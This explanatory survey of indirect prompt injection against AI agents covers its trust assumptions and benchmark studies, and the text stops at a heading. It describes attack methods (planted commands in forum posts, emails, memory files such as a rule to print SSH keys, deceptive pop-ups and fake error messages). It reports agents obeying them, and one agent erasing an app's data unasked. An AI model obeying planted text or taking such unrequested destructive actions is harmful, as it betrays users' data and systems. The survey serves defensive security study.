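# How autonomous agents are attacked through what they see and what their tools return

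## How an agent perceives and acts, and what it takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop until a task is complete. In each cycle, the model receives information about its surroundings, decides on a step and acts through tools or a user interface. Companies now sell agents that answer email, fill in web forms, write and run code, and operate phones. The model's only information about its surroundings is what the software passes to it, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or a tool's output. Much of that material comes from people neither the user nor the developer has dealt with.

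Attackers exploit this by placing an attack in something the agent will read rather than in the user's message, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The first demonstrations, in 2023, relied on planted commands. Developers have since given agents access to screenshots, third-party tools and the user's logins, and some newer attacks contain no commands.

### Booking a meeting, step by step

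Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email from a colleague, Priya, and book the meeting she proposes. The agent fetches the email with a tool and books the meeting through an ordinary calendar website.

Before the user types anything, the model's input already includes a system prompt and tool descriptions. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the software places at the start of every call to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that tool descriptions are usually structured definitions of a tool's name, parameters and behaviour, and that the model uses them to choose which tool to call and how. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that other parties run, and the descriptions of those tools are written by outsiders.

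The software then adds the user's request, and the cycle begins. In the cycle that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to everything the model has received so far, and sends it all back to the model. Here the first call goes to the email tool, and the result is a record with a message number, sender, subject and body.

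The calendar is a website, so the agent now needs a view of the screen. Many agents use both a screenshot and the page structure, a machine-readable description of the interface such as a web page's document object model (DOM) or the accessibility tree that serves screen readers. The model locates the button for a new event and issues an action, which may be just a click at a pair of coordinates. The software delivers the click and captures the screen again. Screenshots, page structure, files and tool results are all observations, meaning the information the agent receives about its surroundings.

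Stored memory is another channel. It holds notes the agent keeps between sessions, such as the user's preference for afternoon meetings. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, places memory outside the loop because memory persists across it. Everything in memory came in earlier through another channel, and it is easy to lose track of which one. In Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, Roesner, one of the researchers who tested seven AI browsers, describes agents that would "mingle information from different origins", probably because they were revising and compressing their memory.

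### One sequence and no enforced record of origin

All of these channels feed into a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text and images. A language model takes in this sequence, called the context, and produces another. The context contains the system prompt, the user's request, Priya's email, the calendar page and the note about afternoons, one after another.

Developers use tags to mark where the user's words stop and a tool result starts, and training is supposed to make the model give a tool result less authority than a system prompt. But the model receives these tags as input, just like the text they mark. Conventional software strictly separates code from data, and Choi and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to the lack of any such enforced boundary inside the context.

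*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much the tags affect the way a model represents text internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifiers identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text outweighed its label. One conversation is thin evidence, but the pattern held in other models, and role confusion correlated with the success of attacks. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak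 data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

An agent's trust in its inputs is therefore implicit. No rule tells it to believe the body of an email as much as the sender field, but nothing in the context makes it believe the body less. The mail service fills in the message number and the sender, while whoever wrote the message controls the subject and the body. All four reach the model as text in one record, separated by punctuation. The software has no record of where each piece of data came from, known as provenance, to consult before it acts. In a Microsoft study, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tested several agents that operate a computer through its screen, mainly OpenAI's Operator, and listed the lack of provenance tracking among the architectural flaws.

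In instruction injection, the model obeys text planted by an outsider as if it were a command, and abandons or extends the user's task. In agent data injection, a term Choi and colleagues introduced, the agent continues the user's task but mistakes planted text for trusted data, such as a sender's name. For example, it might book the meeting the user asked for, but with the wrong person.

### Seven things the agent does not check

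A trust assumption is something that must be true for the agent's action to be safe, and that the agent does not check. Even a task as dull as booking a meeting rests on several:

1. Text that the agent reads is data and not a command.
2. Interface elements, such as buttons and dialog boxes, are what they appear to be.
3. The screen is unchanged when the agent acts.
4. Two views of one screen, the picture and the page structure, agree.
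5. Labels that a tool attaches to its results, such as a sender's name, are genuine.
6. Tool descriptions are honest.
7. The agent uses the user's access only for the user.

Some of these assumptions fail even without an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone call that comes in while the model is working out its next tap, so that a tap meant to send a message answers the call. The fourth assumption is also unreliable. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a human check of Android screens in which 10.6% of the entries in the page structure had no valid counterpart in the picture, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry. The paper also reports 225 elements from 38 unmodified live websites where the structure and the picture disagreed, including clocks, tickers and counters whose captured structure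 was out of date within seconds. An attacker may therefore only need to cause an ordinary fault at a chosen moment.

These assumptions overlap somewhat. A fake button in a product review, for example, can violate both the second and the fifth. But protecting one assumption does not protect the others. A model that never obeyed planted commands would still tap the wrong thing if the screen had changed since the model last looked at it.

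### Who is in a position to break them

Most attackers in this field are unprivileged adversaries, meaning they have no access to the model, its prompts or the user's account and rely on what ordinary third parties can do. The potential attackers, from least to most access, are anyone who can post or send a message, website owners, makers of apps without sensitive permissions, tool publishers, extension makers, and people who have already compromised the agent's software.

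*Mind the Web* (2025) describes the lowest level of attacker access. Its attacker can post comments and reviews, place adverts, and write forum posts, emails or shared documents, but cannot run code, take over a browser session or see the agent's reasoning. This is enough to attack the first assumption, and sometimes the second and fifth. An attacker who owns the website controls the whole page. The attacker in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) has no privileged access to the user's machine or browser profile, but can host pages that ask for passwords, and can show error banners or invented instructions for recovering a lost session.

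An app maker has to get the app onto the user's phone, which is difficult, but the app then needs very few permissions. Qian and colleagues assume an Android app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, so it can't send texts or read contacts. It can still draw anything in its own window and bring another app to the front, as any Android app can, and these two abilities are enough to break the third assumption.

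A tool's publisher writes text that stays in the agent's context from the first call onward, and also controls what the tool returns. Web pages can now offer tools to visiting agents too, through a mechanism called WebMCP. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who gets a script onto someone else's page, for example through an advertising component, and uses it to change which tools the agent can see and select. Extension makers have even closer access because their code runs inside the browser. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analysed 29 AI-themed extensions, including one that the Chrome Web Store listed as an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook. That extension's permissions allowed it to extract sensitive data directly from the structure of a trusted web application. Gaining more access does not always take an attacker more effort, because an official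 store may distribute the extension.

The attacker has the most control in ScreenSwap, an attack from *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). A compromised agent swaps the images of two buttons in the screenshot before it reaches the model, so that a click meant for "Acknowledge Alert" lands on a button that resets credentials. The paper's demonstration clicked the spot itself, without calling a model. An attacker with that much control hardly needs to deceive the model, so most of the attacks that require only a comment, an email or a harmless-looking app are more worrying.

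### The confused deputy

A comment can do so much damage because the agent acts on it with the agent's own authority, not that of the person who wrote it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, was in a system directory and had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

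A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own licence, and had no way to express which it meant to use for a given file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. Hardy did not think that checks on file names would help, since there were other sensitive files, and a user might have a legitimate reason to write to the billing file's directory. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had one for it.

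An agent that books meetings holds the user's authority in much the same way. In the typical arrangement Jones and colleagues describe, the agent works in the user's logged-in session without logging in again between tasks, and the services it contacts cannot reliably distinguish its actions from the user's. The agent is in one respect more vulnerable than the compiler, which received the file name through a fixed slot that only the person running it could fill. The agent has to work out the target of its action from context, where a stranger's text appears next to the user's request.

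Under the same-origin policy, a browser stops scripts from one website reading another website's content. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that, in the least restrictive of them, a malicious site that succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent to get round the policy. For example, the agent may be allowed to read the user's mail when the site is not.

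### Two meanings of a larger attack surface

Shahriar and colleagues define an agent's attack surface as every channel through which an attacker can influence it. People who warn that new features enlarge the attack surface often also mean that a misled agent can now do more harm. The term should cover both the channels and the potential harm, but a feature can greatly increase one and barely affect the other.

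Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a security firm's account of attacks on several unnamed products, treats each tool as a path for data between zones of trust. A tool that fetches web pages lets outside text into the context, which is enough for an attacker to plant a false claim in the agent's answer. If the agent can also send requests to the outside, the attacker can extract the conversation. If it can also access sites where the user has logged in, the attacker can extract private data from those sites. The firm carried out attacks at each of these stages. The ability to send requests made the attacks more serious by letting data out, even though it gave the attacker no new way in. An email tool exposes the agent to text from strangers and also gives it access to the private data in the inbox.

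Most experiments count how often an attack misleads the agent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) instead assumes the agent has been misled and examines what it can still do. Its experiment uses a model instructed to act as a compromised agent, which follows planted instructions even when they conflict with the user's task. The simulated attacks take place on 1,091 real web pages, and the attacker controls only part of each page. The target belongs to the site itself in 959 of the attacks and to a third party other than the attacker in the remaining 132. Such attacks work on today's agents because the model reads the whole page in one call, so text in one part of the page can direct an action on any element.

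Richer perception and more tools should therefore be assessed separately. Giving an agent the page's structure as well as screenshots gives outsiders another place to write but adds little to what the agent can do. It may even help if the software compares the two views. A payment tool from a reliable supplier opens hardly any new channel, but it greatly increases the harm done by every deception that gets through existing channels.

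## Instructions planted in what an agent reads, and training models to ignore them

Research on indirect prompt injection began with the first assumption, that text the agent reads is data and not a command. Earlier attackers typed hostile text directly into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues instead put it in material the model would retrieve while working. Their taxonomy of the possible consequences included data theft, attacks that spread between systems, contaminated information sources and unauthorised calls to other software. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues still call this taxonomy the field's reference framework.

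In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, a repeatable test of this threat. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the tool result containing the bill also includes an instruction to send money somewhere else. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. It measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how much worse it does the user's task, because an agent could avoid every emailed attack by refusing to open email. But AgentDojo runs on simulated tools, and each attack has to succeed within a single task. Newer tests use real operating systems, live accounts and memory that lasts between sessions.

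### Training models to rank their sources

Developers have responded mainly by training models to weigh an instruction by its source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It ranks the developer's system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then text that arrives through tools. Training uses conversations in which a web page or tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as though the planted instruction were not there.

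The companies' published rules for their models follow the same order. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, gives tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside one as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies the same rule to documents, search results and tool results. If Priya emails that the meeting has moved to Thursday, the agent should book Thursday, but if her email contains an order to forward the user's inbox to an outside address, the agent should note the order without carrying it out.

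Many cases are harder to sort. People ask agents to install software by following an online guide, which consists almost entirely of instructions. An agent that ignored every command in its tool results could not do the job, so the model has to judge which commands serve the user's request. Attackers therefore try to make the planted command look like one more step. The ranking is also only a learned tendency. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label, which helps explain why the ranking sometimes fails.

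This kind of training needs a steady supply of attacks that still work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find them automatically through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in a model before releasing that model widely. The company also said that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one is now weak evidence of safety.

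### What developers' own tests show

The success rate of injection attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether the developer's extra protections were running. Both made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the defence it faces, 100 attempts in each of its browser environments. The attacks worked 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% and 1.9%, so the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model in this test.

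Those percentages count individual attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying until one works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that measured repeated attempts. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after 100 attempts would be about 99%. The lower measured figure suggests that some scenarios withstand repeated attacks while others fail quickly.

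How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of interface. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the report on safety and capability tests that a developer publishes with a new model. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason for longer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

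Later models did much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, made its largest gains in agentic safety on prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

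Companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different tests. When VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in spring 2026, Anthropic was using Gray Swan's benchmark, an attack tool called Shade and its own browser environments, while OpenAI was using an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker runs the same tests on many companies' models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest compromise rate, 2.3%, with Claude models close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open models, which anyone can use to build an agent, generally did worse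 than closed ones.

Some of the improvement may also fail to carry over from tests to real use. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. That finding is not specific to injection, but a model that recognises a test could well be more suspicious of planted text there than in a user's inbox.

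### From a forum comment to the user's files

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined whether text on a website could make an agent damage or leak files on the user's computer. They connected a virtual Ubuntu computer to working copies of a forum, a chat service and a shared drive. The user asks for something ordinary, such as installing a program by following advice on the forum. The attacker can write only where any visitor could, and does not know the user's exact request. The attacker marks the planted text as important, presents a harmful step as necessary for the installation, and then gives the genuine steps.

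The researchers paired each of nine user goals with each of 24 attacker goals and made four versions of each pair, for a total of 864 cases. The attacker's goals included deleting a security folder, stopping a system service and sending out a private file. The researchers started each agent on the page containing the planted text, because weaker agents often got lost before reaching it and would have looked safe only because they never saw it. They ran each case three times, used scripts to check the results, and counted an attack as completed if any run achieved the attacker's goal. They used a language model to judge separately whether the agent had attempted that goal.

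| Agent | Attacks attempted | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops flagged attacks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Agents often tried to carry out the attack but lacked the ability to finish it. Leaking a file takes several steps, and no agent managed it through the forum or the shared drive, although GPT-4o tried in 88% and 73% of those cases, respectively. GPT-4o completed more than 90% of the attacks that tampered with the user's data or system, where deleting something takes only one command. The low figure for OpenAI's Operator depends on its user, because the researchers assumed in the last row that the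 user would stop the attack whenever Operator asked for approval before a critical action or warned about a suspected injection.

The agents worked from screenshots. Giving them the accessibility tree could reduce attack success, but it could also make them worse at the user's task. More specific user requests also helped, presumably because they left fewer decisions for the planted text to influence.

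The researchers later tested newer models than those in the table, using a harder version of the test. They took 50 of the cases in which attacks had worked best and made each agent start from the beginning and find the page itself. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25 of the 50 attacks. It failed to reach the page in 15 cases and failed to finish the attack in seven. Claude Opus 4.5's greater skill made it more dangerous to its user, because it rarely got lost and completed 38 of 46 attacks, or 83%.

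Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception to that pattern. It identified the planted text as an attack in 25 cases, compared with three for Opus 4.5, and completed the attack in the other 25. It never failed to complete an attack for lack of skill, so the outcome depended on whether it recognised the injection. Because the researchers chose cases with high attack success, these figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often such attacks succeed in general.

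Add-on defences did poorly on the same 50 cases. No variant of the two detection tools, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, caught more than 30% of the injections. When a system prompt told agents to look out for injections, attacks still succeeded nearly 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator without its checks. Meta SecAlign, an open model that Meta trained to prioritise trusted instructions over untrusted data, still followed the attacker's instructions in about half of the cases.

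### One agent on seven channels

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) kept the agent software fixed and varied the channel that carried the planted instructions. They used OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, and ran it on a rented server with a live browser, Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack accounts, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. All the accounts belonged to the researchers. The attacker wanted the agent to do one of five things: send out wallet information, switch off the firewall, run an unknown script, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency.

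For email, local documents and public tutorial posts on the code-sharing service Gist, the researchers wrote the attack in ten ways. One version put the harmful step at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another included a made-up trail of approvals. In the group chats, an outsider made the request to the agent directly. An attack counted as successful only if the planted material affected the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transaction records.

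| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50 cases) | Local documents (50 cases) | Repository links (4 cases) | Gist posts (50 cases) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

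Zhao and colleagues found that the group-chat attack worked because OpenClaw labeled a group member's messages as the user's before passing them to the model, although it gave tool results a separate label. The attack succeeded even when the attacker had never paired an account with the agent and could not message it outside the group. Even a model that had learned the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have obeyed, because the messages appeared to come from the user, whose instructions the hierarchy requires it to follow. This fault accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6.

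Chat was also the most effective channel in RedTeamCUA, where the agents saw only a screenshot, with no such label. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a forum comment, and that sending data to someone is natural in a chat. So the labelling fault may have worsened an existing tendency to follow instructions that arrive by chat.

Repository links work differently from the other attacks because the harmful behaviour is in code that the agent downloads and runs, so the model need not obey any planted sentence. Each model faced only four such cases, which is enough to show that serious failures are possible but too few to usefully estimate how often they happen. The other three channels are the fairest test of whether agents obey plain commands in what they read, and the models differed widely on them. GLM-5 obeyed planted commands in half of the local-document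 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The study has no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

Across the two studies, capability alone does not predict safety. A more skilled agent completes more of the attacks it falls for, as Opus 4.5 did, and only better recognition of attacks offsets this. Opus 4.6 was both the most skilled agent in RedTeamCUA and the most resistant model in LivePI, which suggests that Anthropic's work against injection had an effect that general improvement alone would not have had.

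### Instructions that stay in memory

Most injections stop having an effect when the task ends, but an instruction that gets into an agent's stored memory can act again in every later session. Gadgil and colleagues, at the University of Washington, compare this difference to the one between a malicious script that runs once, when someone follows a bad link, and one that a website stores and serves to later visitors.

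They studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the workspace of an invented software engineer. Both products keep memory in ordinary text files. The agent loads some of these automatically at the start of a session and reads others if they seem relevant. The researchers planted one of three rules and then gave the agent a normal task:

- In an automatically loaded file, a rule told the agent to add code to every new Python file that would read and print the user's private SSH key, a login credential. The rule presented this as a licence audit.
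- In a file of project preferences, a rule told the agent to install an outdated package with known security flaws.
- In a file on general behaviour, a rule told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

The table gives the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the rule.

| Model | Print the SSH key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
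|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never printed the key, but both usually installed the flawed package, which looks like routine setup. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the rule as legitimate, copied it into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package. Each rule was in a different file, so the columns do not show which kind of harm is easiest to cause.

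When the researchers ran three sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to print the key every time but left the planted rule in the file in all ten sequences. In the credit card case, it warned the user and offered to delete the lines, but this still leaves the rule in place for the next session. A user who is close to a usage limit may then switch to a weaker model that obeys it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 more often deleted the rule about the key and replaced it with a security rule of their own.

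Earlier sessions could also make an attack stronger or weaker. Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because it found the code in a file from the first session and took it for the project's normal style. Opus 4.7, by contrast, installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that rule came first, but never after it had encountered the rule about the key. The researchers suggest that the more blatant attack had made the model suspicious.

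All of this assumes that the attacker has already got text into the memory file. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues could not easily get agents to write planted content into their own memory files. But users can add it themselves by copying a ready-made configuration from a public repository, as many now do. Other memory designs may be easier to plant text in. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack on systems that save past exchanges and retrieve the relevant ones later. A single interaction plants an entry that steers later answers towards an output the attacker chose. The target outputs were harmless, so the paper demonstrates control over what the agent writes but not over its actions.

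### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who studies it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to a summary by Gadgil and colleagues, attackers who tailored their strategy to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

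The defence tested in LivePI should be read with the same caution. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that allow a tool call, block it or refer it to a person. With these in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, and the rules interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the researchers had written the rules for the kinds of attack in LivePI and then reran those attacks. They say the result is not evidence of general protection.

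The main results of RedTeamCUA and LivePI also come from attacks with fixed wording, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often than these results indicate. But RedTeamCUA makes attacks easier in one way, because the planted text always fits the user's task, which a real attacker would have to guess. Anthropic's tests allow many adaptive attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do, though the company runs them on its own products.

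The claim that agents implicitly trust what they read is therefore too broad when applied to plain commands. The best closed models of late 2026 usually recognise a command that arrives in a tool result, so an attacker has to keep trying or disguise the command very well. Some widely available open models still obey such commands most of the time. Even a well-trained model is vulnerable when the software presents a stranger's words as the user's, or loads them from a file that normally holds the user's own rules, because the model has learned to treat those sources as authoritative. Learning to ignore commands also doesn't help much against agent data injection, which needs no command.

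## Pop-ups, posts and product listings that mislead screen-reading agents

Agents also treat interface elements as what they appear to be. An attacker can exploit this with a dialog box that looks like a necessary step, a product listing that contains a false error message, or an icon that resembles the one the agent needs. Many of the deceptions researchers have tested also include a short instruction, so they overlap with planted commands.

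### Pop-ups that copy the user's request

Zhang, Yu and Yang added clickable pop-ups to two existing tests of agents in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024, published at ACL 2025). OSWorld sets tasks on a desktop computer, and VisualWebArena sets them on websites. The researchers used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. Some agents saw only a screenshot, while others saw a screenshot with each element tagged, plus the accessibility tree.

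Each pop-up had a headline that summarised the user's request, a line telling the agent where to click, and something that looked like an OK button. If the user had asked for a new username, the pop-up appeared to be about changing it. The researchers also put similar text in the accessibility tree for agents that read it. An advertiser or someone who emails a clickable image could get a pop-up like this onto the screen, but normally wouldn't know what the user had asked for.

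On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. The clicks had no effect, but the average share of tasks completed still fell by 47%, from about 35% to 18%. Under attack, no agent completed more than 10% of the OSWorld tasks, which took more steps. Agents still completed around 45% of the VisualWebArena tasks, which often needed only a few correct steps.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the pop-up at a time. Agents clicked blank pop-ups less than 4% of the time, so they were responding to the text. They still clicked more than 55% of the time when the word "advertisement" replaced the OK button. Knowing the user's request helped the attacker most. When a model had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for the screenshot agent on OSWorld, and from 62% to 8% on VisualWebArena. The 86% figure therefore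 applies to an unusually well-informed attacker. But even a low click rate per step can be serious, because a task has many steps and one click may be enough to cause harm.

Telling agents in the system prompt to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. The click rate went from 93% to 96% for the screenshot agent and from 62% to 60% on VisualWebArena. The researchers suspect that the agents could not tell pop-ups from the rest of the interface. Telling agents to ignore on-screen clicking instructions as well lowered the screenshot agent's rate to 52%, but had no further effect on VisualWebArena and could make an agent ignore legitimate instructions. An agent's stated reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect an attack. In one successful attack, the agent wrote a correct plan to click an airline's departure field and then clicked the pop-up.

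The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, so the 86% figure is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. In later studies, newer models still misjudged what was on a screen, but those studies tested other kinds of deception, so they don't show how far the click rate on these pop-ups has fallen.

### False messages inside phone apps

On Android, outsiders usually lack the permissions needed to put a pop-up over someone else's app. So in *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied text that third parties can already write, such as product descriptions, social media posts, reviews and adverts. The attacker they assume cannot change an app's code or anything the operating system controls.

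The researchers built AgentHazard to simulate misleading content without having to plant it in each service. It includes an Android app that monitors the screen through the phone's accessibility features. When the app finds a chosen element, such as the title of a post, it draws new text over it in a matching style. It also changes the element in the page structure, so that the screen image and the page structure match. The agent receives the altered screen, and the software records whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentHazard needs extensive access to the phone, but a real attacker posting or selling on the service would need only an account.

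The live part of the test has 58 tasks in eight apps. The researchers ran seven agents (M3A, T3A, AutoDroid, SeeAct, CogAgent, UGround and Aria UI), mostly with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. They wrote the misleading text at three levels:

- A bare instruction, such as one to click, misled agents 9.8% of the time.
- An instruction that mentioned the user's task misled them 24.8% of the time.
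- Text written by hand for the situation, such as a false report that the app had not started correctly, misled them 28.8% of the time.

A software template can produce the second kind, so an attacker gains most of the benefit with very little effort. The hand-written messages are closest to pure deception. They persuaded agents to stop the task early 43.1% of the time and to click something 34.9% of the time, but to leave the current screen only 8.5% of the time. Mixing all three kinds of message on one screen helped the attacker, while repeating the same message in several places did not. In a small test on 18 tasks, the mix misled one agent 83.3% of the time.

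In one run, a user asked an agent to delete a single recipe from a recipe app. The agent read a planted message falsely saying that the task could not be done, and concluded that the app was broken. It then opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data without asking the user. A filter for dangerous commands would not have caught the message, because it never told the agent to erase anything.

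These agents were weak by current standards. Even without an attack, they completed only 6.5% to 48.3% of the tasks, depending on the agent and model. Some of the apps, such as an expense tracker and a calendar, also probably contain mostly the user's own entries, and it is not obvious how an outsider would put a message there. The other part of AgentHazard is closer to the threat the researchers describe. It uses 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps, including Twitter, YouTube and Spotify, and people selected screens where third parties could control some of the content.

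### The effect of adding images

The screenshot test also compared agents that saw only the page structure, only the picture, or both. The table gives the share of cases in which the planted text misled the agent.

| Model | Page structure only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

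All three models were easiest to mislead when they had both the picture and the page structure. Liu and colleagues suggest that models accept what they see in a picture without considering its context, and that the page structure then seems to confirm it. Comparing the two could not have exposed the deception, because AgentHazard changed both in the same way. A real app would likewise include a dishonest seller's description in both. The comparison between input types is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers used a different agent design for each.

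More information also made the agents better at their work. Without an attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right action 82.3% of the time with both the screenshot and the page structure, and 72.7% with the structure alone. Under attack, those figures fell to 64.1% and 63.1%, so the attack removed nearly all of the screenshot's benefit but did not make it a disadvantage. GPT-4o did worse with the screenshot under attack, choosing correctly 32.6% of the time with both views and 40.4% with the structure alone. Whether the extra information is worth the risk therefore depends on the model as well as the attack.

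Altered text inside an app is also harder to detect than a pop-up. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to look for suspicious content in screenshots. It flagged 98.3% of the screens with pop-ups, 37.9% of those with altered app text, and 10.3% of those with no attack.

Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on ordinary tasks. Its accuracy without an attack rose from 32% to 50%, but the share of cases in which it was misled also rose, from 27.9% to 46.4%. Training on examples with attacks brought that share down to 33.0%, still above the original 27.9%. This version was the most accurate of the three under attack, but it was right only 30% of the time.

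### Harmless icons in the wrong place

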